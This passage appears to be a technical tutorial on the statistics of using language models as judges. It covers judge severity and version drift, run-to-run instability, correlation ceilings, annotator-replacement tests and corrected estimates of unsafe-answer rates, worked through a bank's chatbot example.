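Two equally good systems could easily differ by as much as these 17 improvements if a single judge scored them, though the improvements may still be real. The 0.54 comes from the nine-judge panel, the general rubric and a very mixed group of systems. Two versions of the same chatbot probably share most of the features that judges like or dislike, so the detectable difference between them may be smaller.

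Anand found that the median of 53 published improvements in win rate was 7.0 percentage points, less than the 8.6-point advantage a response gets from being shown to the judge first. With one judge and balanced order, the smallest detectable difference was 10.1 points for 500 questions, the size of Arena-Hard, and 9.8 points for the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2. At those sizes, 37 of the 53 improvements were too small to detect.

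Anand puts this down to measuring a small effect with a few hundred questions, but his variances point to the judge instead. The system-by-judge variance in the pairwise trial was 0.0011, so with unlimited questions the minimum detectable difference for one judge would be

1.96 √(2 × 0.0011) = 0.092

or 9.2 points. A benchmark with 805 questions is already close to that limit, and a second judge would lower the figure to 7.1. The ceiling of 0.986 is consistent with this because the systems in the trial were so unequal, with win rates from 10% to 87%. One judge can rank systems that far apart and still be unable to separate two that differ by seven points.

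### Runs

Two audits from 2026 measured how much a judge changes between runs and between versions. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data.

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, sent a commercially hosted model 100 requests to rank ten solutions to an arithmetic problem, then repeated them exactly the next day. The full ranking was the same 78 times out of 100, below the 99 that the study required. The top choice was the same 95 times, and 98.6% of the pairwise orderings were the same. Agreement on full rankings was lower than on pairs because a ranking of ten solutions contains 45 pairs, and a single swap is enough to make two rankings differ.

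When Zhu and Zhang repeated the requests in ten batches over two days, the median agreement between full rankings was almost the same within a day (0.805) as across days (0.800), so the delay did not cause the disagreement. Agreement for models from four providers ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. The data that the original provider returned with each answer, including the model's name, never changed, so an evaluator could not have detected the problem from the logs.

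Server traffic may be part of the explanation, because a server that processes many requests together can produce slightly different arithmetic results. On a server that the researchers controlled, agreement between well-formed rankings was 0.987 with no other traffic and 0.893 with eight other streams of requests. Traffic can therefore cause changes of this size, but this test does not show that it caused them at the commercial providers.

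The task probably exaggerated the instability. In the researchers' first campaign, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong for about 84% of the problems, so the model had to rank solutions that were nearly tied. Evaluators who use each full ranking should still expect such noise, but it has much less effect on an average of separate labels over many answers.

### Severity and versions

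In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Differences between essays, which were the object of measurement, and between their topics accounted for 60.2% of the variance in scores. Judge severity accounted for 16.7%, judge-by-essay disagreement for 14.3%, and run-to-run variation for 7.8%. The most severe judge's average was 219 points below the most lenient judge's on the same essays.

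Given these variances, rerunning the same judge helps little when a mark has to represent more than that judge's opinion. The index of dependability, Φ, which counts differences in judges' severity as error, is 0.60 for one judge and one run. Unlimited runs of that judge would raise it only to 0.65, while one run from each of three judges would raise it to 0.82. Much of the run-to-run variation was also avoidable, since between 38% and 100% of it, depending on the judge, came from the sampling temperature, which Sunkavalli had set at 0.7.

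Repeating the scoring also didn't make the marks accurate. Even with three runs, the best judge's error was smaller than the gap between two trained human raters on only one of four sets of English essays. Correcting for severity helped more. Sunkavalli used 100 Brazilian essays with human marks to estimate each judge's average offset, then subtracted it from the judge's scores on other Brazilian essays. This reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. The remaining error came from disagreement about particular essays, which a fixed correction can't remove.

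A judge's severity can also change when its developer releases a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays.

| Older and newer judge | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they went in both directions even within the Sonnet line. If the bank scored last year's chatbot with Sonnet 4.5 and this year's with Sonnet 4.6, it might conclude that a better chatbot had become worse. Scoring both chatbots with the same version avoids most of the problem, if that version is still available. The provider withdrew one of Sunkavalli's judges during the study.

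The bank can watch for such changes by rescoring a fixed set of answers on a schedule. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

### Why the answers differ

Judge severity was one of the largest sources of variance for the essays, but it was negligible for the safety labels. The scale explains much of this difference. Judges that mark out of 1,000 can differ widely in their average scores, while judges that label nearly everything "safe" can't differ much in how often they use that label.

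Which differences count as error depends on the object of measurement. Sunkavalli treated the essay as the object, so a good essay and a bad one by the same student are two essays of different quality. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, made the student the object, with four pieces of writing each, so a student who writes one story well and the next one badly adds error to the measurement. Anand made a similar choice when he counted each model with each prompt configuration as a separate system. When he treated the models themselves as the objects, the MT-Bench ceiling for nine judges fell from 0.600 to 0.404.

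The mix of answers also affects how much of the variance comes from disagreement between judges, even if the judges' behavior doesn't change. Suppose three judges label the bank's 100 answers. They all call 93 safe and one unsafe, and they split over the other six, with each judge casting the only "unsafe" vote on two of them. Item-by-judge disagreement is then about 69% of the variance. If the bank adds 50 answers that every judge calls unsafe, the share falls to about 6%, although the judges still disagree about the same six answers. A high share can therefore mean that the judges disagree often, or only that the answers differ little in how safe they are.

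Systems are also harder to rank reliably when they resemble one another. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, real differences between systems accounted for 2.8% of the variance on the MT-Bench questions and 15.7% on the Arena-Hard questions. A single judge would put adjacent systems in the top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, which is close to chance.

The bank therefore can't take its variances from someone else's benchmark, but it can copy the design. In his study of political answers, Messing found that a $16 pilot with 30 items, three wordings, three judges and five runs identified the same largest source of variance as the full study for ratings, and the same three leading sources for pairwise comparisons. The pilot's items were a subset of the full study's, which made agreement more likely. The pilot's projection of the total error was about 6% off for pairwise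 comparisons and 26% too low for ratings, so a pilot of this size is better for choosing whether to add items, wordings, judges or runs than for calculating a final margin of error.

The table shows how more data affects a chatbot's average score. The "More questions" column refers to more questions of the same kind. It does not apply to the label on a single answer.

| Source of error | More questions | More judges | More wordings | More runs | What else helps |
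|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is better at some questions than others | Shrinks | No effect | No effect | No effect | Choosing questions that separate systems well |
| Judges disagree about particular answers | Shrinks | Shrinks | No effect | No effect | Clearer criteria, where the rubric is at fault |
| One judge prefers a chatbot's style | No effect | Shrinks | No effect | No effect | A better rubric, or pairwise comparison |
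| One judge is severe throughout | No effect | Shrinks | No effect | No effect | Correction against human marks; it cancels in a ranking |
| One wording raises or lowers every score | No effect | No effect | Shrinks | No effect | Using the same wording for every chatbot |
| A judge's label changes from run to run | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks | A lower temperature |
| Judges prefer the answer shown first | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Showing each pair in both orders |
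| The judge's version changes | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Scoring a fixed set of answers again |
| All the judges share a bias | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Paired edits with known correct labels |
| Customers ask different questions from the test | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | A sample of real conversations |

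## Reading a correlation between a judge and human raters

Variance components show how much scores depend on the choice of judge, but not how closely the scores follow people's ratings. Evaluators usually measure that with a correlation, such as "the judge correlates 0.57 with humans". A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they show no such pattern. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, lists 13 studies in which judges' correlations with experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. A correlation of 0.57 is below that median, but it can describe a good judge or a bad one, depending on how noisy the human ratings are, who gave them and how much the answers differ.

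The correlation of 0.57 comes from Narayanan (2026), *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, in which the model Qwen2.5 32B scored the coherence of 1,600 summaries from SummEval that 16 systems had written for 100 news articles. Three experts had already rated the same summaries from 1 to 5, and the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.568 with the experts' averages. The model dates from 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to current judges, but a newer judge's correlation needs the same checks.

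### Attenuation and the ceiling

Let Y be the panel's average rating of an answer, and T the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give. The difference between them is an error e that comes from having only a few raters:

Y = T + e

If e is unrelated to T and to the judge's score J, it adds nothing to the covariance, so Cov(J, Y) = Cov(J, T). It does add to the variance of Y. The panel's reliability is the share of that variance which is not error, R = Var(T)/Var(Y). A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

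corr(J, Y) = corr(J, T) × √R

Noise lowers the correlation, an effect called *attenuation*. Even a perfect judge, with J = T, would have a correlation of only √R with the panel, which is called the *ceiling*.

For coherence, Narayanan put the reliability of a single expert at 0.559. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters:

R_k = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁) = (3 × 0.559) / (1 + 2 × 0.559) = 0.79

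The ceiling on the correlation is √0.79, or about 0.89. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.568 by this ceiling gives about 0.64, which estimates how well the judge would correlate with a very large panel of such experts. The same formulas show how much a raw correlation depends on the number of raters.

| Experts in the panel | Reliability | Ceiling | Expected correlation for this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
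| 1 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |

Spearman's full attenuation formula, given in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, also includes the square root of the judge's reliability. Correcting for that too would show how well the judge might do if the bank averaged many runs. Unless the bank plans to average runs, it should not correct for the judge's noise, because that noise will be in the scores it uses.

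Ratings are often uneven, with more raters on some answers than on others. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, estimates the reliability in that case as

R = 1 − (average of s_i²/m_i) / Var(Y)

where answer i has m_i ratings with variance s_i². He recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. To test the formula, he split the raters of four datasets into halves, since R should match the correlation between the two halves' averages. On one set of speech clips, R was 0.798 and the correlation 0.801. The worst match was 0.258 against 0.297.

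### What the correction assumes

The derivation assumes independent errors, and the coherence ratings probably violate that assumption. The SummEval experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of the rise may come from experts correcting real oversights. If some of it comes from experts copying one another, the panel looks more reliable than it is, so the ceiling of 0.89 may be too high and the corrected 0.64 too low.

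The judge's errors can also be related to the panel's. If a judge's training data included the published ratings, for example, it might reproduce that panel's chance errors. According to *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, related errors can raise or lower a correlation, and the simple correction works only when the errors are unrelated.

The correction is also unstable when reliabilities are low. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* reports a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80 but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though no correlation can exceed 1. An evaluator should therefore report the raw correlation and the panel's reliability alongside the corrected correlation.

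The ceiling can be much higher than human performance, though the two are easy to confuse. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses fluency ratings of language learners by 80 trained raters. The average of their ratings had a reliability of 0.979, which put the ceiling at 0.99, but a typical rater's correlation with the consensus was only 0.62. A model with a correlation of 0.70 would be far below the ceiling and still better than a typical trained rater. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, report both the ceiling and individual human performance for this reason.

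Some researchers report how many human raters a judge is equivalent to. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5's ratings followed the group average about as well as the mean of two randomly chosen participants did. The coherence judge would count as less than one expert, because its correlation is 0.64, while a single expert's expected correlation with the average of an unlimited panel is √0.559, or 0.75.

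### The same judge against another panel

Five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 summaries under the same written instructions. Narayanan compared the judge's coherence scores with their averages as well.

| Coherence | Three experts | Five crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the panel's average | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Ceiling | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Judge's correlation with the panel | 0.57 | 0.03 |
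| After correction for noise | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| One rater's correlation with the rest of the panel | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Variance explained by which system wrote the summary | 30.0% | 0.6% |

Noise can't explain the judge's correlation of only 0.03 with crowdworkers, because the crowdworkers' average was slightly more reliable than the experts'. The judge doesn't seem to be the cause either, since the experts' averages had a correlation of only 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Across six sizes of the judge model, its correlation with experts, averaged over four criteria, rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, while its correlation with crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

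The crowdworkers' ratings hardly varied with the length of the summary or with the experts' overall opinion of it. Narayanan found that they varied with the news article, so the crowdworkers may have been reacting to something that all 16 summaries of an article shared. But the article explained only 13% of the variance, and about 6% is expected by chance, so most of what the crowdworkers agreed on is still unexplained. The result also doesn't show that experts are better raters, because the two panels followed different procedures and the crowdworkers never saw one another's scores.

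In the formula for attenuation, T is the average that more raters *of the same kind* would give. The correction removes the noise in a panel's estimate of its own T, but not the difference between that T and another panel's. A correlation therefore applies only to the judge and the kind of raters it was compared with. The bank's advisers might rate safety by the size of the possible loss, while its customers rate it by how reassuring the answer sounds. A judge could then correlate well with the advisers and badly with the customers, and a reader who saw only "correlates 0.57 with humans" wouldn't know which group the bank had asked. The bank should report who the raters were, what instructions they were given and whether they conferred.

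The last row of the table suggests a simple check. Before using ratings to validate a judge that will rank chatbots, the bank can calculate how much of the variance in the ratings depends on the chatbot. With 16 systems, chance alone would give about 0.9%, so the crowdworkers' coherence ratings carried no detectable information about which system was better. Ratings that pass this check may still be invalid, and the check doesn't work when all the answers come from one chatbot. The bank can also have a second group rate some of the same answers and compare the two groups' ratings. Published data seldom allow this comparison. Of 13 resources that Narayanan audited, only SummEval supported it for individual items.

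### Why disputed items flatter a judge

An average over all items can also hide where a judge goes wrong. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used MNLI, a dataset in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from five people. The judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, labelled each item 20 times, and the table compares its most common label with the majority human label.

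| Human labels on the item | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha between judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge seems to match the human raters overall, but it made clear mistakes on items where the raters were unanimous. Its better results on disputed items offset those mistakes in the comparison.

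Those better results are partly misleading, because the human column compares individuals while the judge's column compares two majorities, and majority voting reduces noise. Disputed items also make human agreement easy to beat. If two advisers disagree about whether an answer is safe, a judge that flips a coin must match one of them. Over many such answers, it agrees with each adviser about half the time, while the advisers never agree with each other. When Elangovan and colleagues simulated a random labeller, it looked competitive when many items were disputed and poor when most were not.

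The 1.00 is slightly unfair in the other direction, because that row contains only items on which everyone agreed. A sixth person would probably have disagreed with the other five on some of them too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, avoid this by setting aside one of three human coders. They call a text clear if the other two agree, and compare each model with the coder they set aside. In the half of their studies where people agreed more, the models matched that coder on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones.

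The bank can do the same with three advisers. It sets one aside, takes the answers on which the other two agree, and counts how often the judge and the third adviser each give that same label. It repeats this for each adviser, then does the same for the answers on which the other two disagree. These groups can be small and consist mostly of one label, so the bank should report raw agreement and label counts with alpha here too. For a safety judge, the answers that everyone calls unsafe matter most, because if the judge passes them, disagreement about what safety means can't explain the error.

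### The range of the answers

Like a generalizability coefficient, a correlation depends on how much the answers differ in quality. Suppose a judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, the score's correlation with true quality is 0.89. If the answers are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the judge's errors are just as large. This effect is called *range restriction*.

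Cumlin shows how large such drops can be with an automatic scorer of speech quality. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.873 on a full set of 2,500 clips, 0.621 on clean clips and 0.392 on clips with bursts of distortion. The ceilings fell less, from 0.954 to 0.816 and 0.701. He takes the remaining gap as a sign that the scorer could improve on those clips. He may be right, but dividing by the ceiling corrects only for noise in the human ratings. A narrower range of quality would also make the scorer's own errors larger relative to the differences between clips.

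When scores barely vary, a correlation can't reliably show whether a judge and human raters agree. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge and 16 experts gave nearly all the answers high marks for actionability. Their correlation on that criterion was low and not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that they disagreed.

An evaluator can also widen the range, on purpose or by accident. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports human ratings of 300 responses drawn evenly from the low, middle and high thirds of the judges' scores, and cautions that the wider spread raises agreement on this sample. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding weak systems to a comparison similarly raises agreement on rankings, even if the judge can't separate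 the best systems.

### Correlating better than a second person

Model judges sometimes agree with people more than people agree with one another. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), two experts graded each answer that six models gave to 413 questions about European business decisions. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, filled in the same forms. The table gives Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

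| Basis of the ranking | Two experts | Judge and one expert | Judge and the experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Rubric scores | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Arnal and colleagues think the judge's advantage is an artefact of its exaggerating the differences between models. The experts' average rubric scores for the six models ran from 3.04 to 4.14, and the judge's from 2.72 to 4.54. Stretching the scale can't fully explain the advantage, because τ depends only on the order of the scores. Exaggeration raises a correlation only if the differences between models grow relative to the scatter in the judge's scores for individual answers.

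A judge can correlate more strongly with an expert than a second expert does, even if it gives a chatbot's best and worst answers the same score. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 between chatbots and 1 among the answers of each chatbot, and each expert adds random error with a variance of 3. Two experts then have a correlation of 2/5, or 0.40. A judge that ignores the answers and gives each one its chatbot's average quality has a correlation with an expert of 1/√5, or about 0.45.

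Nobody knows how much of the EuroExec result is due to this. A judge with less random error than an expert would also correlate better, and that would be a real advantage. Calculating the correlation separately for each model's answers would help distinguish the two explanations. Arnal and colleagues also tested only one judge.

### Agreement in level

Adding two points to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so a high correlation is no evidence that a judge's scores are at the right level for a pass mark. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.275 and were 23.0 points too high on average. Qwen2.5 7B's scores correlated at 0.340 and were 9.5 points too high. The two judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.531, more strongly than either set did with the human ratings.

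Unlike a correlation, alpha falls when a judge scores consistently higher or lower than the human raters, which is one reason it can be well below a correlation on the same data. Elangovan and colleagues found that a GPT-4-based judge rating the relevance of SummEval summaries had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the experts but an alpha of 0.25. Another judge, Mistral Large 2, never gave the lowest mark for coherence and almost never gave the highest, although the experts' median was the highest mark for more than 24% of the summaries.

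An average bias can also hide errors in the level of scores. On the EuroExec rubric, the judge scored the best model 0.40 points higher than the experts did and the worst model 0.32 points lower, but the differences cancel almost exactly over all six models. A *Bland–Altman plot* would show this pattern because it plots the difference between two raters' scores against their average. A constant bias appears as a shift, and an exaggerated spread appears as a slope. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives an example where the rank correlation is 0.94 even though the bias runs in opposite directions at the two ends of the scale.

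### Tests for replacing a human rater

None of these statistics comes with a rule for deciding when a judge is good enough to take a person's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one. It needs at least three people who label the same random sample of 50 to 100 items. The evaluator sets aside one person, j, and checks on each item whether the judge or person j comes closer to the labels of the others. Let a_j be the share of items on which the judge is at least as close, and h_j the share on which person j is. Ties count towards both. The hypotheses are

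H₀: a_j ≤ h_j − ε

H₁: a_j > h_j − ε

where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. The evaluator runs a paired t-test for each person and corrects for the number of tests. If the judge wins against at least half of the people, it passes. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tried did so.

Suppose the bank sets aside one adviser on 100 answers. The judge and the adviser tie on 84, the adviser is closer on 10, and the judge is closer on 6. Then h is 0.94 and a is 0.90. The judge trails by 0.04, which is within the allowance ε of 0.10, but the one-sided p-value is about 0.07, so the judge doesn't win. With 200 answers in the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.02. A judge can therefore fail the test just because the sample is too small.

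In many projects each item goes to a different few raters, which rules this test out. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-Test*, therefore compare panels instead of people. Their procedure resamples the items many times, draws three human labels for each item, and calculates alpha. It then swaps one of the three labels for the judge's and calculates alpha again. With R_h for the human panel and R_m for the mixed one, the hypotheses are

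H₀: R_m + ε ≤ R_h

H₁: R_m + ε > R_h

For three labels, the default allowance is ε = 0.1 × (1 − R_h), or a tenth of the human disagreement. If the advisers' alpha, R_h, is 0.60, ε is 0.04. The judge passes if R_m − R_h + ε is above zero in at least about 95% of the resamples. This test accepts a judge that raises the agreement, unlike the equivalence test that He and colleagues used.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. With the default prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed, and with the best prompt for each judge, 95 did. Results depended heavily on the dataset. On one about loneliness, the human raters had an alpha of 0.90, and swapping in even the best judge's labels lowered it to 0.61. They also checked the test itself on a set of images with known correct labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human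 raters, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Both tests compare the judge with one typical rater, but a bank that adopts a judge will usually replace the whole panel. Suppose three advisers and the judge each mislabel 10% of the answers at random. With enough answers, the judge passes both tests. But the advisers' majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time, so replacing all three with the judge would more than triple the errors.

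Whether a judge passes this test depends on who is on the panel, and so does a correlation. On DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool of raters. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within 13 demographic groups, three of them failed among Latinx raters. Neither this test nor a correlation can detect an error that the judge shares with the raters, such as overlooking tax penalties.

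### When people agree little

In the 14 political science studies that Nakamura and colleagues replicated, models agreed more with people when people agreed more with each other. Three doctoral students and 13 models applied the same written rules to 100 texts from each study. The table leaves out the oldest and weakest model.

| Studies | Average alpha among people | Average alpha between models and people |
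|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human coders on quality alone. Their coders were students who also wrote the study. They worked without training or practice rounds, and they wrote the rules from the published articles with GPT-5.5's help. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more, so the study shows that recent models match attentive people who have only the written rules.

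Matching human raters is a modest achievement when their alpha is 0.28. It can justify replacing them with the judge, since the bank loses little by swapping one noisy label for another, but it doesn't justify relying on the labels. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, even a judge that labelled at random began to pass their test once human alpha fell below 0.1, and they advise using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

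How the bank should respond depends on why its advisers disagree. If the rubric is vague, the bank can rewrite it. For one of the 14 studies, Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and alpha among the human raters rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 under the new rules, although two weak ones did worse. If the advisers make random errors, the bank can average the scores of more advisers. In the fluency study, a single rater had a reliability of 0.37, while the average of 80 raters had a reliability of 0.98. Such an average is a much better standard than any one rater, and a judge that only matches a typical rater would fall well short of it.

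If alpha stays low after both remedies, the advisers may hold different standards. A form that allows each adviser only one label can hide this difference. A judge could match a typical adviser and still reject advice that half of the advisers consider safe.

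## Drawing conclusions about rates and rankings

The comparisons so far have checked a judge's labels against people's labels one answer at a time. The bank's decisions usually depend on many labels together, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are unsafe or the order of several chatbots. A judge can be good enough for estimating the share but poor at ranking, or the reverse. Suppose 4% of chatbot A's answers and 6% of chatbot B's are unsafe, and two judges each label a very large number of answers from both chatbots.

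| | True rate of unsafe answers | Rate from judge X | Rate from judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 4% | 8.0% | 5.5% |
| Chatbot B | 6% | 9.5% | 4.5% |

Judge X puts the chatbots in the right order but overstates both rates, so a bank with a limit of 7% would wrongly reject both. Judge Y is within 1.5 points of each true rate, which is close enough for that limit, but it reverses the order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) defines a judge's bias on a system as the judge's average score for that system minus the true average. A bias that is the same for every system cancels in a ranking, as a judge's severity does, but even a small bias can reverse the order if it differs between systems.

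### Correcting a rate

Suppose the bank's judge labels 1,000 new answers and flags 80 of them, or 8%, as unsafe. The judge's *sensitivity* (Se), the share of unsafe answers that it flags, is 0.80. Its *specificity* (Sp), the share of safe answers that it passes, is 0.95. If θ is the true share of unsafe answers, the share flagged should be

p = θ × Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

The first term is the unsafe answers that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives

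θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.04

The corrected rate is 4%, half the judge's figure. Of the 1,000 answers, about 40 are unsafe, and the judge flags 32 of them along with 48 of the 960 safe ones. Most of its flags are false alarms because safe answers are much more common. The size of the error depends on the true rate. The judge's figure would be right on average if 20% of answers were unsafe, and too low if more were.

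Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend it for judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. It can't be used for the judge that labels everything "safe", because that judge has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, which makes the formula divide by zero.

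### The cost of a small calibration set

The bank has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, a group of answers that both the advisers and the judge have labelled. Those estimates have errors of their own. With n test answers, and m_s safe and m_u unsafe answers in the calibration set, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m_s + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m_u] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

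The three terms in the square brackets come from the test answers, the specificity estimate and the sensitivity estimate. The table applies the formula to the bank's numbers.

| Test answers | Safe answers in calibration set | Unsafe answers in calibration set | Standard error of the 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 3.0 points |
| Unlimited | 100 | 100 | 2.8 points |
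| 1,000 | 170 | 30 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1.5 points |

With 200 calibration answers split evenly, about 85% of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity, so having the judge label more test answers hardly reduces it. The split of 170 safe and 30 unsafe answers follows a rule that Lee and colleagues derive for dividing a fixed number of human labels. The rule assigns more labels to safe answers here because nearly all the test answers are safe, so a small error in the estimated specificity affects almost all of them.

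An ordinary 95% interval around the raw 8% runs from 6.3% to 9.7% and doesn't include the corrected rate. With the even split, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from 0% to about 9%. If the bank's limit is 7%, it would hold the chatbot back based on the raw rate and release it based on the corrected rate. But the recommended interval includes values on both sides of 7%, so the bank doesn't yet have enough human labels to decide.

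Lee and colleagues checked their intervals on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They estimated the win rates of six models, using 10% of the voted comparisons for calibration. The 95% intervals contained the win rate from the human votes in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

### How many human labels a judge can save

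If the advisers label a random sample of the chatbot's answers, the bank can also estimate the rate from their labels alone. A third method, called *prediction-powered inference*, combines the advisers' labels with the judge's. The basic version takes the judge's rate on a large set of answers and adds the average difference on the random sample, calculated as the advisers' labels minus the judge's. A refined version gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative.

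Dorner and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no labels, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can beat the refined version. They measured its benefit by how many times more human labels would be needed to get the same precision without the judge. That factor is at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the system itself succeeds. In that case the judge can save at most half of the human labels, however many answers it scores.

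A very safe chatbot meets this condition with almost any judge. The bank's chatbot answers safely 96% of the time, and the judge labels 94.4% of its answers correctly. The squared correlation is 0.29, so the factor is at most 1.4. The table compares the three methods when the advisers label 200 randomly chosen answers and the judge labels an unlimited number.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
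| Advisers' labels alone | 1.4 points |
| Judge's rate, corrected for sensitivity and specificity | 2.1 points |
| Refined prediction-powered inference | 1.2 points |

The bank would do better to use these labels alone than to apply the sensitivity and specificity formula. The formula uses the advisers' labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores what they show about the rate itself. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where none of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one from human votes alone. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

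The limit on savings has exceptions. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system it evaluates could save up to three quarters of the labels. To meet that condition, the bank's judge would have to mislabel no more than 2% of answers. This is most plausible where checking an answer is much easier than writing one. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, judges more than doubled the effective number of human labels only when strong models judged weaker ones. The models were from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on which models an evaluator uses. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) likewise reported that GPT-4's labels increased the effective number of human labels by up to 50%.

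### When calibration does not transfer

The sensitivity and specificity formula is more useful than prediction-powered inference when the human labels aren't from a random sample of the answers being tested. The formula requires the judge to make errors at the same rates on both sets, but the share of unsafe answers can differ. Prediction-powered inference also requires that share to match. Suppose the bank deliberately builds a calibration set that is half unsafe, and the judge flags 42.5% of it, which is 7.5 points too low. The basic version of prediction-powered inference would add 7.5 points to the 8% and give 15.5%, nearly four times the true rate of 4%, which the formula would still recover.

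Neither method survives a change in the judge's error rates. Suppose the bank extends the chatbot to pensions. The judge flags 8% of the pension answers too, but a calibration set of pension questions puts its specificity at 0.90. The formula now gives

θ = (0.08 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = −0.02 / 0.70 = −0.029

A rate of −2.9% is impossible. A judge with a specificity of 0.90 would flag about 10% of answers even if all of them were safe, so the 0.90 and the 8% can't both describe the same kind of answers. The calibration did not transfer, perhaps because the advisers chose harder pension questions than those in the test. Chance is another explanation if the calibration set is small, since with only 100 safe answers the specificity has a standard error of three points.

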